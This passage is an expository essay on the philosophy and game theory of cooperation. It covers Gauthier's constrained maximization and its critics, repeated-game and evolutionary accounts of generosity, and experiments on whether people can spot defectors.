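Gauthier recognized that transparency was too much to assume, and gave a second argument for agents who are only translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individual people, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act.

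The second argument uses two chances in addition to the constrained share *r*:

- *p* is the chance that two constrained agents who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained agent who meets a maximizer will take it for a constrained one, cooperate, and get nothing while the maximizer gets 3.

In all other meetings nobody cooperates, and each player gets 1. We can therefore start both types at 1 and add what they gain or lose. A constrained agent gains 1 whenever it cooperates with another, which happens with probability *rp*. It loses 1 whenever a maximizer exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its average is 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*. A maximizer gains 2 whenever it exploits a constrained agent, so its average is 1 + 2*rq*. The constrained agent does better when

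*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, which simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

Gauthier stated the condition for any prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs scaled so that exploiting a cooperator brings 1, mutual cooperation brings *u″*, no cooperation brings *u′*, and a cooperator whose partner defects gets 0. The same steps then give

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/(*r*(*u″* − *u′*)).

The first term compares what a maximizer gains by exploiting someone with what constrained agents gain by cooperating. The second reflects what constrained agents lose to maximizers, and it grows as constrained agents become rarer. Dividing the standard payoffs by 3 makes *u″* two thirds and *u′* one third. The first term is then 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so their sum is 1 + 1/*r*.

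| Constrained share | *p*/*q* must exceed | If *p* is 80%, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| nearly 100% | 2 | 40% |
| 50% | 3 | 27% |
| 25% | 5 | 16% |
| 10% | 11 | 7% |
| 1% | 101 | 0.8% |

Suppose that *p* is 80% and *q* is 20%. If half the population is constrained, constrained agents average 1.3 and maximizers 1.2. If only a tenth is constrained, constrained agents average 0.9 and maximizers 1.04. Agents read one another equally well in both populations, but in the second, constrained agents do worse than if they had never cooperated.

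A constrained maximizer who knew these numbers would not accept such a loss. In the second population, only about 31% of the partners who look constrained will return her cooperation, so giving is worth 0.62 to her. She therefore holds back, as the second part of Gauthier's definition requires, and gets 1. If every constrained agent does the same, the maximizers have nobody to exploit and also get 1, so her disposition gains her nothing.

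Caution doesn't always make constraint the better disposition, either. If half the population is constrained and *q* rises to 40%, two thirds of the partners who look constrained will cooperate, which is enough for her to cooperate too. She averages 1.2, while the maximizers average 1.4.

The first few agents to adopt constraint are in the worst position, because the ratio they need grows without limit as *r* approaches zero. They might still gain if they met one another more often than by chance. Suppose a tenth of the population is constrained but half of their meetings are with each other. With *p* at 80% and *q* at 20%, they again average 1.3, and the maximizers, who now seldom meet them, average about 1.02. Brian Skyrms simulated a related game about dividing a good and found that a modest tendency to meet one's own type made every population settle on equal shares. The Stanford Encyclopedia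 of Philosophy's article on game theory and ethics describes this as a way Gauthier might have strengthened his case, but adds that explaining how a trait could spread doesn't show that acting on it is rational.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the inequality to allow for accidental exploitation, where one constrained agent recognizes another who fails to recognize it. With the standard payoffs, this helps constrained agents as a group. If each has an independent 80% chance of recognizing the other, both do so in only 64% of meetings. But in another 32%, one gives and the other keeps, so they get 0 and 3, an average of 1.5 each. Overall they average 1.8, the same as if both cooperated in 80% of meetings and neither did in the other 20%. We can therefore read *p* as each agent's own chance of recognizing a constrained partner. This works only because 3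 and 0 have the same sum as 2 and 1.

Franssen also objects, more seriously, that the argument fits only a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff develops a similar point. Gauthier treats *r* as fixed, but the other people are supposed to be rational too, and to be choosing their dispositions for the same reasons. If everyone else is constrained, an agent gains by being constrained as long as *p* is more than twice *q*. If nobody else is, an agent that cooperates with those who look constrained can only lose. Choosing a disposition is then itself a stag hunt, in which it is best to do what the others do.

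Gauthier called the choice among dispositions a "heuristic device" for expressing the idea that a rational disposition is one that maximizes utility. Mintoff concludes that this doesn't answer the objection, because we would still have to say which dispositions other people have and why those stay fixed. The argument gives members of a mostly constrained society a reason to stay constrained, but it gives a society of maximizers much less reason to change.

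### How it differs from guilt, reputation and evidence

Gauthier deliberately left feelings out of his argument. In a passage that MacIntosh quotes, he writes that he has not appealed to "any affective disposition," because assuming that people dislike maximizing would make his opponent's position too easy to defeat. He expects societies to teach their members to feel guilty about acting as maximizers, but he wants people to have a reason for constraint before they feel that guilt.

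Guilt lowers the payoff Frank's honest player would get from exploiting, whereas Gauthier's player could get the full 3 and still takes 2. If the payoff from exploiting were 30, guilt of 1.5 would not stop Frank's player, but a constrained maximizer would still honor the trust because she compares 2 with 1. It would be harder to justify becoming a constrained maximizer, however, since with half the population constrained, the general inequality would require *p* to be more than 30 times *q*, rather than 3 times.

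MacIntosh doubts that Gauthier can avoid a view like Frank's. A disposition to cooperate might be a mechanism that makes the agent cooperate whatever she wants at the time, but then it is hard to see how her act is voluntary or rational. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, which MacIntosh thinks is the better interpretation. But then she is doing what she most wants, so she is a straightforward maximizer with unusual preferences, much like Frank's honest player, who is a maximizer with a conscience.

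Constrained maximization also differs from concern for one's reputation. Gauthier insisted that constrained maximization is not "straightforward maximization in its most effective disguise." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Robert Sugden's strategy of cooperating with everyone except those who have cheated an innocent partner. If others follow this strategy, a straightforward maximizer who expects to keep meeting them will follow it too. But in a series with a known end, she will defect in the last round. A constrained maximizer who expects her partner to cooperate will cooperate even then, because she compares the result of cooperating with what both would get if neither cooperated.

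Another argument for cooperating in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma relies on similarity. If Bill is very similar to Rose, then her giving is evidence that he will give too. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act partly by what it would indicate about the world, so Rose should take this evidence into account. Suppose the probability that Bill makes the same choice as Rose is *m*. Giving is then worth 2*m* to her and keeping is worth 3 − 2*m*, so she should give if *m* is above 75%. Causal decision theorists reply that her choice has no effect on his, and that keeping brings her 1 more whatever he does.

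The trust game shows that Gauthier's argument doesn't depend on similarity between the players. The second player chooses after the first has handed over the resource, so the choice is no longer evidence about anything the second player still needs to know. An agent that follows evidential decision theory therefore takes the 3, even if the two players are exact copies. A constrained maximizer honors the trust, and her disposition benefits her through ordinary cause and effect, because others see it beforehand and respond to it.

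### Which dispositions Gauthier compares

Showing that constraint is better than straightforward maximization doesn't show that it is the best disposition available. Gauthier compares only the two, and many of his critics have objected that there are others, including some that cooperate only as much as they must.

Danielson's reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with partners who would cooperate if it did and defect if it didn't. It does as well as a constrained maximizer when it meets straightforward maximizers, constrained maximizers or its own copies. But it defects against people who cooperate with everybody, because they would cooperate anyway, and so gets a payoff of 3 where a constrained maximizer would get 2. If a tenth of the population cooperates unconditionally, reciprocal cooperators average 0.1 more than constrained maximizers. By Gauthier's own standard, they have the more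 rational disposition, although they exploit the most generous people.

The reciprocal cooperator's advantage over the constrained maximizer may not last, because unconditional cooperators also lose to straightforward maximizers and so are likely to be scarce. Some agents might also refuse to cooperate with anyone who would exploit unconditional cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator would get 1 instead of 2 from each of these agents, and would do worse than a constrained maximizer if they outnumbered the unconditional cooperators. The best disposition therefore depends on which others are present.

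Half-hearted honesty raises a harder problem. Suppose everyone can see that Bill gives only 60% of the time when he expects Rose to give. Giving is worth 1.2 to Rose, which is more than 1, so she gives. Bill then averages 2.4, while a fully honest partner would get 2. As his rate of giving falls toward half, his average rises toward 2.5 and Rose's gain shrinks almost to nothing.

Gauthier's fairness condition doesn't prevent this as it stands, because it requires only that the plan be fair if both follow it, and a plan for both to give is fair. He could tighten the definition so that Rose gives only if she expects to end up with something close to a fair share. She would then turn Bill down, which would leave her 0.2 worse off, and if enough people did the same, Bill would do better to be fully honest. But Gauthier would then have to show that Rose gains by being so strict, and the comparison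 with straightforward maximizers doesn't show that.

Mintoff lists six critics who complain that Gauthier considered too few dispositions, and records no reply from Gauthier. Mintoff states, without arguing for it, that if we compared a wider range, some disposition other than straightforward maximization would still be rational, but it would not be Gauthier's. Danielson's programs suggest why it is hard to say which disposition would be rational. Any program can meet any other, including ones nobody has written yet, so there is no complete list of opponents to test them against.

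## The view that rational agents should go on maximizing

The Foole in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) argues that breaking a covenant can be reasonable. He accepts that people make covenants and that others will call him unjust if he breaks one. But he thinks each man is responsible for his own preservation and contentment, so reason allows him to keep a covenant or break it, whichever benefits him. In the trust game, he would see no reason to take 2 when he could take 3.

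Hobbes answered that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee. A man who breaks faith and gets away with it has been lucky, and luck doesn't make the act reasonable. He added that nobody can survive without allies. A man who declares it reasonable to deceive those who help him can't expect any group to take him in, except by mistake. It would be foolish to rely on other people's mistakes.

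Gauthier took seriously the word "declares" in Hobbes's answer to the Foole. On his reading, the Foole has no allies because others know how he is disposed to act, whether or not he has ever broken a covenant. But a maximizer can agree with all of that answer. If breaking faith risks exile, then keeping faith usually serves his own goals best, and a prudent Foole will keep it. The maximizer and Gauthier disagree only about a breach that the maximizer has good reason to think safe. Defenders of maximizing say that it is then rational to exploit the other party, however useful it was to be trustworthy. They also say that long-run interest can explain most of the cooperation that Frank and Gauthier attribute to an inner constraint.

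### Making oneself irrational on purpose

In Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a burglar orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one until he does. Complying would be no less dangerous, because the family could then describe the getaway car, which would give the burglar a reason to kill them all. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He begs the burglar to shoot, and the threats stop working. The man's actions under the drug's influence are irrational, even though it was rational for him to take it.

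Darwall (1986) explains in *Rational Agent, Rational Act* how Parfit extends this to promises. Parfit discusses the theory that the rational act is always the one that would make the agent's own life go best. Someone who follows this theory may do badly through his own fault, by misjudging what is good for him. The harder case is someone who always picks the best available act and still ends up with less than he would have had with a different disposition. This happens to a visible maximizer in the trust game, who never makes a mistake but gets 1 because nobody offers him the chance to get 2.

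Parfit didn't think this counted against the theory, because the theory is about which acts are rational. If being trustworthy benefits us, acquiring a disposition to keep our word is a rational act. Keeping our word later is a different act, and it can be irrational. We can approve of the first act and not the second without contradicting ourselves, as we can with the drug.

Darwall compares this to a familiar position in ethics. Consequentialists think the right act is the one with the best consequences, but they can grant that someone who always calculates consequences will make a poor friend, and that the world is better with friendships in it. John Stuart Mill complained that critics of utilitarianism "confound the rule of action with the motive of it."

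Parfit accepts an odd implication of his position. If the rational act is whatever is best for the agent, it can be rational for him to stop believing a true theory because believing it makes him worse off. A man whose partners can see that he thinks it rational to exploit them has a reason to stop thinking so, even if he is right. So the maximizer can't get the benefits of being trustworthy just by understanding his situation. He has to forget what he understood, or bind himself so tightly that it no longer affects what he does. This is hardest for an agent that keeps reviewing its own reasons.

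### From a good disposition to a rational act

Gauthier needs the principle that if it is rational for an agent to have a disposition to choose in a certain way, it is also rational to make the choices that come from it. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. Parfit attributes a more specific version to Gauthier's early work: it is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better.

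We can test this with a case with lower stakes than the burglary. An eccentric offers a man ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose him, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of his own hair whenever he hears someone shout "Eureka!" He presses it and takes the money, and within the four hours his roommate shouts the word. Pressing the button was clearly rational. But tearing out his hair gains him nothing, and if he can resist the urge, it seems that he should.

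If he had foolishly refused the offer, it would still have been rational for him to acquire the disposition. If we should act on every disposition that it would have been rational to acquire, he should then tear out his hair for free, which is absurd. So the principle has to be limited to dispositions that people actually acquired. This is awkward for Gauthier, because in his theory morality consists of terms that people would have agreed to in a bargain that never took place. He has to explain why that bargain binds anyone if the man isn't bound by the ten-million-dollar offer he refused.

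The eccentric paid the man to press the button and didn't care what he did afterward, whereas the first player in the trust game hands over the resource only because he expects the second player to honor the trust. Gauthier could therefore limit the principle further, to dispositions that benefit us because other people expect us to act on them. This would exclude the hair-pulling and still cover promises.

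However, it would also cover Parfit's cases of a disposition to carry out threats and a disposition to ignore them, since both work through what others expect. Suppose that a man has learned to ignore all threats, so that nobody gains by threatening him. Someone who hasn't noticed the change threatens to set off a bomb that will kill them both unless the man hands over a coconut. The man had good reason to acquire his disposition, and it has probably spared him many other threats. It is still hard to believe that he would be rational to let the bomb kill him rather than give up the coconut.

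Gauthier later required that keeping a commitment leave the agent better off than if it had never made one, which deals with this case. Honoring trust meets the requirement, but ignoring the bomb threat doesn't, since a man without the disposition would have lost a coconut but survived. Carrying out a threat that has failed to deter usually fails the requirement too, because it harms the agent in a way he would have avoided by never making the threat.

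But this requirement doesn't exclude the hair-pulling. A man who tears out some of his hair and keeps ten million dollars is much better off than if he had never pressed the button. To exclude both cases, Gauthier would need the later requirement and the condition that the benefit came from other people expecting the act. Otherwise he has to say that the man should tear out his hair.

The later requirement also weakens promises. Suppose a borrower would have 1 without a loan and expects to have 2 after repaying it. Her business then fails, and repaying would leave her with only 0.5. Since this is less than she would have had without the loan, the requirement no longer gives her a reason to repay. In his 1986 book, Gauthier had said that a constrained maximizer may have to do her part even then. A lender who knows she accepts the later view can expect repayment only when things go well for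 her, and may ask for collateral after all. Guilt can still motivate her to repay when things go badly, since a borrower can feel guilty about defaulting on a loan she wishes she had never taken.

### Changing preferences or keeping a resolution

MacIntosh raises a problem about timing. Suppose we grant that acts inherit their rationality from dispositions. Before the first player decides, the second player does best to have a constrained disposition. Once the first player has transferred the resource, that disposition is no longer needed, and a maximizing one would bring 3 instead of 2. So the reasoning that led the second player to adopt constraint now leads the second player to drop it and become a maximizer. Exploiting then comes from a disposition that is rational to have, so the Inheritance Principle supports exploiting.

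Gauthier could reply that the disposition has to be permanent, because nobody would trust it otherwise. MacIntosh answers that this only explains why an agent would want to be stuck with the disposition at the start. Once others had done their part, the agent would be glad to be rid of it. If it couldn't be, its cooperation would result from a rational choice but not itself be rational, like the behavior of the man who took the drug.

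MacIntosh's solution is for the agent to change its preferences. Suppose the second player comes to value honoring the trust of people like itself as much as 1.5 units of payoff. Honoring is then worth 3.5 to it and exploiting is worth 3, so it honors the trust because it prefers to. It has no reason to drop the new preference afterward, because it would judge that change by its new preferences. The agent can also adopt the preference without waiting for others to do so, because the preference applies only to partners who share it and so doesn't lead the agent to cooperate with exploiters.

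This explains how cooperating can be rational, but only by making the agent a maximizer with different preferences. It also works only for people who can acquire such a preference because they see that having it would be useful. MacIntosh thinks that people who can't do this could still cooperate by giving themselves a permanent mechanism, but that they would then be acting irrationally.

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, defends an agent who can cooperate without acquiring a taste for fairness. A naive agent plans to honor its partner's trust, then exploits the partner when the time comes. A sophisticated agent foresees this and arranges something that will bind it, such as collateral. A resolute agent makes the plan and carries it out. If arranging collateral uses up 0.3 units, the sophisticated agent ends with 1.7 and the resolute agent with 2, although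 both care equally about the payoffs. The naive agent ends with 1 if its partner can tell that it is naive. McClennen concludes that rational people who know each other to be rational should cooperate for their own sake.

McClennen also denies that resolute agents act against their preferences. On its own, 3 is better than 2, but a resolute agent at the last step of a plan prefers completing the plan to abandoning it. He therefore concedes that "constrained" may be misleading. The usual view is that preferences shouldn't shift with context, and psychologists such as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman have shown that different descriptions of the same options can lead people to make inconsistent choices. McClennen agrees that such shifts are often irrational, but argues that this one is useful and therefore rational.

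MacIntosh asks why an agent who still prefers the larger payoff should keep to its resolution. McClennen's best answer is that agents who ask this at the last step do worse over the whole game. That is true when partners can tell resolute agents from naive ones. But both may sincerely intend to honor the trust when they make the plan, so a partner would have to tell which of them will still intend to later.

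Darwall traces the dispute to the two sides' different starting points. Parfit starts with an aim and judges acts, motives and beliefs separately by how well each serves it, so he has no reason to expect a good motive always to lead to a good act. Gauthier starts in part with an idea of what a rational person is like, and treats that person's choices as evidence about which acts are rational. Darwall also finds a tension in Gauthier's position, because Gauthier's reason for accepting utility maximization comes from starting with an aim, as Parfit does. If reason only serves the agent's ends, it is hard to see why a player who can take a payoff of 3 should take 2.

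Parfit therefore seems to have the stronger argument about which act is rational once the resource has changed hands. But a maximizer who is right about this still ends with a payoff of 1 if his partners can see that he will act on it.

### Morality as an equilibrium of repeated play

In *Playing Fair* (1994), the economist Ken Binmore compares attempts like Gauthier's to show that rational players would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to trying to square the circle. The payoffs are supposed to include everything the players care about, so if someone would rather cooperate, the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma for that person. Binmore thinks people cooperate because most of the games they play in real life are repeated, and that morality is a set of customs for playing those games.

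In a repeated game, cooperation doesn't require a conscience. Suppose two players with the standard payoffs cooperate until one defects, after which neither ever cooperates again. A player that defects now gets 3 instead of 2, but then gets 1 instead of 2 in every later round. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, it can expect four later rounds, so it gains 1 by defecting and loses 4. Cooperation is worthwhile as long as the player can expect at least one more round, which requires at least a 50% chance of continuing. Neither player can then gain by changing its strategy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

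Never cooperating is an equilibrium of the same game, and so are many arrangements in which one player does better than the other. According to the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any division that gives each of them more than they would get without cooperation. Binmore thinks the purpose of fairness norms is to help people settle on one equilibrium out of many, as a custom of driving on the right does. On this view, morality can help people choose a cooperative arrangement, but it can't make them act against their long-run interests.

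McClennen describes another situation in which maximizers cooperate without any inner constraint. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma announces a choice, and can revise it after hearing the other's. A referee carries out the choices only once both players stand by them. Neither player can defect while the other cooperates, because the other would revise, so two maximizers will cooperate. Cooperation is therefore not always a sign of a constrained disposition.

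Anonymous one-shot laboratory games are harder to explain on Binmore's view, because many people cooperate in them although they have nothing to gain. He replies that people bring habits from everyday life into the laboratory and cooperate less as they gain experience with the game. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, review a similar idea from evolutionary psychology, the mismatch or "big mistake" hypothesis. If our ancestors lived in small groups and rarely met anyone only once, their descendants may treat strangers as if they will see them again. Critics point out that our ancestors probably did meet strangers, for example in trade and feuds. People also cooperate less when an interaction is about to end or won't be repeated, so they can evidently tell such interactions from ongoing ones. Even fish seem to adjust how much they cooperate to how likely they are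 to meet again.

### Generosity from uncertainty about meeting again

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that natural selection could have produced generosity toward strangers even if people can tell one-shot interactions from repeated ones fairly well. Their main idea is that people can't be sure, when they choose, that they will never meet someone again, so they can make two kinds of error. Cooperating in a game that turns out to be one-shot wastes one favor, while defecting in a game that turns out to be repeated can ruin a long and valuable relationship.

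Delton and colleagues simulated populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. In each generation, they paired the agents at random. Some pairs played a prisoner's dilemma once, and others played it for an unpredictable number of rounds. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Agents that chose to cooperate played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying their partner's last move. Agents that chose to defect did so in every round. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring.

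Before choosing, each agent saw an imperfect cue about which kind of game it was in and correctly worked out the probabilities. It also inherited a tendency to cooperate when it believed the game was one-shot. In the first generation, this tendency was close to zero, which is optimal according to standard theory. The tendency would have stayed near zero if that had been the best strategy.

Instead, it rose sharply. In one set of runs, half the games were one-shot, and an agent that believed its game was one-shot had a 16% chance of being wrong. Such agents evolved to cooperate 87% of the time when repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and 96% of the time when they lasted ten. With a clearer cue that reduced the chance of error to 7%, they still cooperated 47% of the time when repeated games lasted ten rounds.

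Cooperating in the first round lowers an agent's payoff by 1 whatever its partner does. If the game continues and its partner also plays tit for tat, each later round brings the agent 2 instead of 0. In a five-round game, the four later rounds bring 8 in total, so cooperating raises the agent's expected payoff if the chance of a repeated game with a tit-for-tat partner is more than 12.5%. In a ten-round game, the later rounds bring 18, and the chance has to exceed only 5.6%. If nearly all partners in repeated games cooperate, a 16% chance of a repeated game is enough for either length, and a 7% chance is enough for ten rounds.

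In a second set of simulations, agents always acted on their beliefs, defecting whenever they believed a game was one-shot, but the amount of evidence they needed for that belief could evolve. They evolved to need so much evidence that they cooperated in about 60% of one-shot games and defected in only 1% of repeated ones.

Krasnow and Delton (2016), in *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?*, apply the argument to Frank's example of a traveler who tips in a restaurant he will never visit again. They compare this generosity to the taste for rich food, which evolved when calories were scarce and still makes people eat more than they need. In their account, the traveler tips because his ancestors did better by treating strangers as people they might see again. He does not tip to maintain his character or show it to others.

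This explanation is less opposed to inner constraint than it first appears. A straightforward maximizer would also cooperate if it thought there was a 16% chance of a long and profitable relationship, so most of the generosity in the simulations is a good bet. If a cue reduced the chance to, say, 1%, a maximizer would defect, but the agents in the first simulations would usually go on cooperating, because they have a single inherited tendency for every game that they believe to be one-shot. Delton and colleagues suggest that selection may have given people a motive to be generous even where they see nothing to gain. If so, their model explains how repeated play could have produced something like a conscience without anyone having to detect it, rather than showing that people have none.

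### The agent that defects first

The model allows only agents that cooperate from the start and agents that never cooperate. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that an agent could easily defect in the first round and begin cooperating only if the game turns out to be repeated. For a more general version of the argument, they cite *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017). In an earlier model by Adam Bear and David Rand, evolution never favored agents whose first impulse was to defect and who cooperated only on reflection. Jagau and van Veelen showed that this result depended on an assumption about how the costs of deliberation are distributed. Under other assumptions, agents can evolve that defect by instinct but, after deliberating, cooperate when their choice will have later consequences.

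The benefit of defecting first depends on how partners respond. With the payoffs from Delton's simulations and a partner who plays tit for tat, an agent that defects first gets 3 in the first round instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. If there is a second round, the agent cooperates while its partner retaliates, so it gets −1. After that both cooperate. Defecting first therefore gains the agent 1 in a one-shot game but loses it 2 in a repeated game, where it gets 2 over the first two rounds instead of 4. Cooperating first is better only if the chance of a repeated game is above one third. An agent that thinks the chance is 16% should defect first and make amends if the game continues.

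Defecting first would always gain 1 against a partner who forgives immediately, but it would destroy the relationship with a partner who never forgives, in which case the original result would still hold.

Luke McNally and Colby Tanner raised a similar objection soon after the paper appeared. In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton, Krasnow and colleagues conceded that the advantage of cooperating first might be smaller if agents could start by defecting and cooperate later, but held that selection would still favor it. The calculation above and later simulations by Matthew Zefferman suggest that selection doesn't always do so. According to Raihani and Bshary, Zefferman found that the advantage shrank greatly when agents could forgive and repent, and that selection sometimes favored defecting first. Delton and Krasnow disputed his conclusion in a 2014 commentary.

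Delton and colleagues also replied that agents who defect first are a poor model of people, who are often generous on the first move. But the model is supposed to explain this generosity, and it can't do that if it leaves out a strategy because people don't use it. As Raihani and Bshary suggest, it would help to find out whether people forgive a partner who defects at first and then cooperates.

The case for beginning with defection is stronger when partners are free to leave. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, study players who can end a partnership after any round and find a new partner who knows nothing about their past. If everyone else cooperated from the first round, an agent could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner, getting 3 in every round with the standard payoffs while honest players got 2. Cooperation by everyone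 from the start therefore can't be an equilibrium. In the cooperative equilibria, new partners both defect for one or more rounds before they cooperate, so that players gain nothing by repeatedly starting again. With the standard payoffs, one round of defection isn't enough, but two are if a partnership has at least a 62% chance of surviving each round.

Graser and colleagues nevertheless found that the option to leave raised average cooperation by 42% across the conditions they simulated, because agents could escape defectors. Long-run interest can therefore support a great deal of cooperation between established partners. But it gives strangers a reason to start cautiously, and many people are generous to strangers from the start.

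Akdeniz and van Veelen add that people in experiments distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that are not. They also doubt that repetition would have been frequent enough where it mattered most. Two neighbors may exchange small favors every week, but one may have a chance to betray the other for a large gain only once in many years. The weekly favors give them a reason to be honest in small things, but much less reason to pass up the large gain.

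*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) questions whether repeated play reliably leads to cooperation. In its models, players take turns giving each other any amount they like, and each gift doubles in value. Cooperation evolved easily when strategies were simple. It broke down when agents could also use "ambiguous reciprocity", responding to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones. Once cooperation was common, small chance changes in how cooperators responded to gifts allowed ambiguous agents to invade. Less generous agents later replaced the ambiguous ones. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference. These results suggest that a population may not stay in a cooperative equilibrium for long, though they don't refute Binmore's claim that cooperation can be an equilibrium.

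Competition between groups alone did not reliably produce cooperation either, but combining it with repeated play did. Under both conditions together, agents evolved to be generous to members of their own group and to give less and less to outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-shot game in Papua New Guinea, where people responded cooperatively to members of their own group and uncooperatively to others.

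### What remains without repetition or reputation

Binmore, Frank and Gauthier can all explain why people keep their word to those they expect to meet again. They disagree about what people would do if there were no prospect of a later meeting and no chance that anyone else would find out. These conditions are hard to create even in a laboratory, because a subject may not believe the experimenter's promise of anonymity, or may believe it and still feel watched. Some experiments have found that even a picture of eyes makes people more generous, although Raihani and Bshary note that others have failed to reproduce this.

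If the conditions were convincing, Binmore would expect people to defect, at least after some practice. Delton and colleagues would expect many to stay generous, because generosity evolved to operate even when a second meeting looks unlikely. A person with Frank's kind of conscience would also still feel guilty about exploiting someone who had trusted him. Cooperation that persisted in experienced players would therefore be evidence against Binmore's view, but it wouldn't show whether the feeling behind it evolved as a signal to partners or because people might meet those partners again.

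If Delton and colleagues are right, being trustworthy is advantageous because some strangers turn out to be long-term partners, and it would be advantageous even if nobody could recognize it in advance. Frank's and Gauthier's accounts require partners to recognize trustworthiness before they decide whether to deal. In a one-shot game between strangers who can observe each other first, those who later honor trust should therefore receive more of it than those who later betray it.

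## Whether people can tell who will keep faith

Researchers have tested this by letting strangers talk and then asking them to predict one another's choices in a game. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, explain that in a good test, real money depends on both the choices and the predictions, and anyone who plans to defect has a reason to hide it. Many studies of first impressions don't meet these conditions. Some count a judgment of character as accurate if it matches what the person says about himself, even though he may be lying. Others use photographs or videos of players who did not yet know that a game was coming, so they had no reason to seem more honest than they were.

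### Predictions after half an hour of talk

Frank himself ran the best-known test, with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. For *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), they had 99 students who had never met talk for 30 minutes in groups of three. The students knew that each of them would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two, for the standard payoffs in dollars. They could promise to cooperate, but the promises were not binding. Each student then chose whether to cooperate with each partner and predicted what that partner would do. The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

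*Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), by the same three researchers, describes games of this kind more fully. Players chose in separate rooms. Each then received one payment that combined the results of both games with a random amount, so nobody could work out what a partner had done. When players were not allowed to make promises, economics majors defected 72% of the time and other students 47%. When promises were allowed, the rates were 29% and 26%. The researchers recorded several of the conversations in which promises were allowed, and in all of them each player promised to cooperate with each partner. So a promise alone couldn't have shown who would keep it. A player who predicted well must have noticed something else, such as how the partner made the promise.

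Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments and pooled the results with those of Frank's experiment and two earlier replications, one by Jeannette Brosig and one by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt. Altogether, 702 people made 1,368 predictions after talking for 10 to 30 minutes. The analysis left out players who openly said they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would have made people look better at detecting defectors.

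Pooling the six studies gave an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio here is the odds that players predict cooperation from someone who goes on to cooperate, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who goes on to defect. Blind guessing would give a ratio of 1. If players expect cooperation from 50% of the defectors, a ratio of 2.19 means that they expect it from 69% of the cooperators.

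The results varied a lot between studies. One of the three new experiments found no ability to predict, with a ratio of 0.90 and an interval from 0.47 to 1.73. It had the largest groups, with up to four people, and Sparks and colleagues suggest that players may have learned less about each partner. The other two experiments gave ratios of 2.19 and 4.00. The 4.00 came from the only experiment in which players would find out what their partners had done, so it is weaker evidence about secret betrayal. Without that experiment, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99.

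This level of accuracy would help the first player in a trust game a little. Suppose half of strangers are honest, and the player trusts 69% of the honest ones and 50% of the others. Then 58% of the people the player trusts will be honest, so the player earns an average of 1.16 from trusting them rather than 1.

This accuracy is much lower than Frank's population model requires, since scrutiny in that model gives certainty. In a population that is 75% honest, people with this accuracy would raise the honest share of their partners only to 80%. Their average payoff would rise from 1.5 to 1.61, so examining partners would be worthwhile only if it reduced their payoff by less than 0.11.

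### Small talk with no game in view

Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, removed the warning that a game was coming. They recruited 105 students for what they described as a study of small talk and had them chat for ten minutes in groups of three. The students learned only afterward that they would play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group, for three times the standard payoffs in dollars. They also earned a dollar for each correct guess about a partner's choice.

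Players cooperated 66% of the time. They correctly guessed how their partners had treated them 109 times out of 206, compared with 108 expected by chance. Over 90% of players made the same choice toward both partners, so there was a consistent tendency to detect. Players seem to have based their guesses on their own behavior. In 87% of cases, they expected a partner to do what they had just done to that partner. Because they guessed after choosing, some may have expected a defection to justify their own.

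People who watched the conversations on video without knowing what they would have to predict were right 228 times out of 409, compared with 210 expected by chance. The difference is just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Viewers who knew about the game beforehand did no better than chance.

Manson and colleagues also checked four gestures that an earlier study, co-written by Frank, had linked to selfish play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the face and touching the hands. Players who made these gestures more often were no more likely to defect. However, in the earlier study, which also didn't tell players about the game in advance, strangers who had talked face to face predicted one another better than those who had chatted online, so the evidence from unannounced games is mixed.

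People predict better when defectors have a reason to deceive them, possibly because an announced game gets players to talk about what they intend to do. Manson and colleagues point out that players then have to detect a lie rather than a defector. This fits Frank's example of the blush, which appears when someone lies about his intentions but not when he talks about his classes. If this explanation is right, people have to ask for a promise before they can learn much about a stranger's honesty. They can usually do that in a business deal, but not when they are deciding whom to approach.

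### Predicting a choice without reading a character

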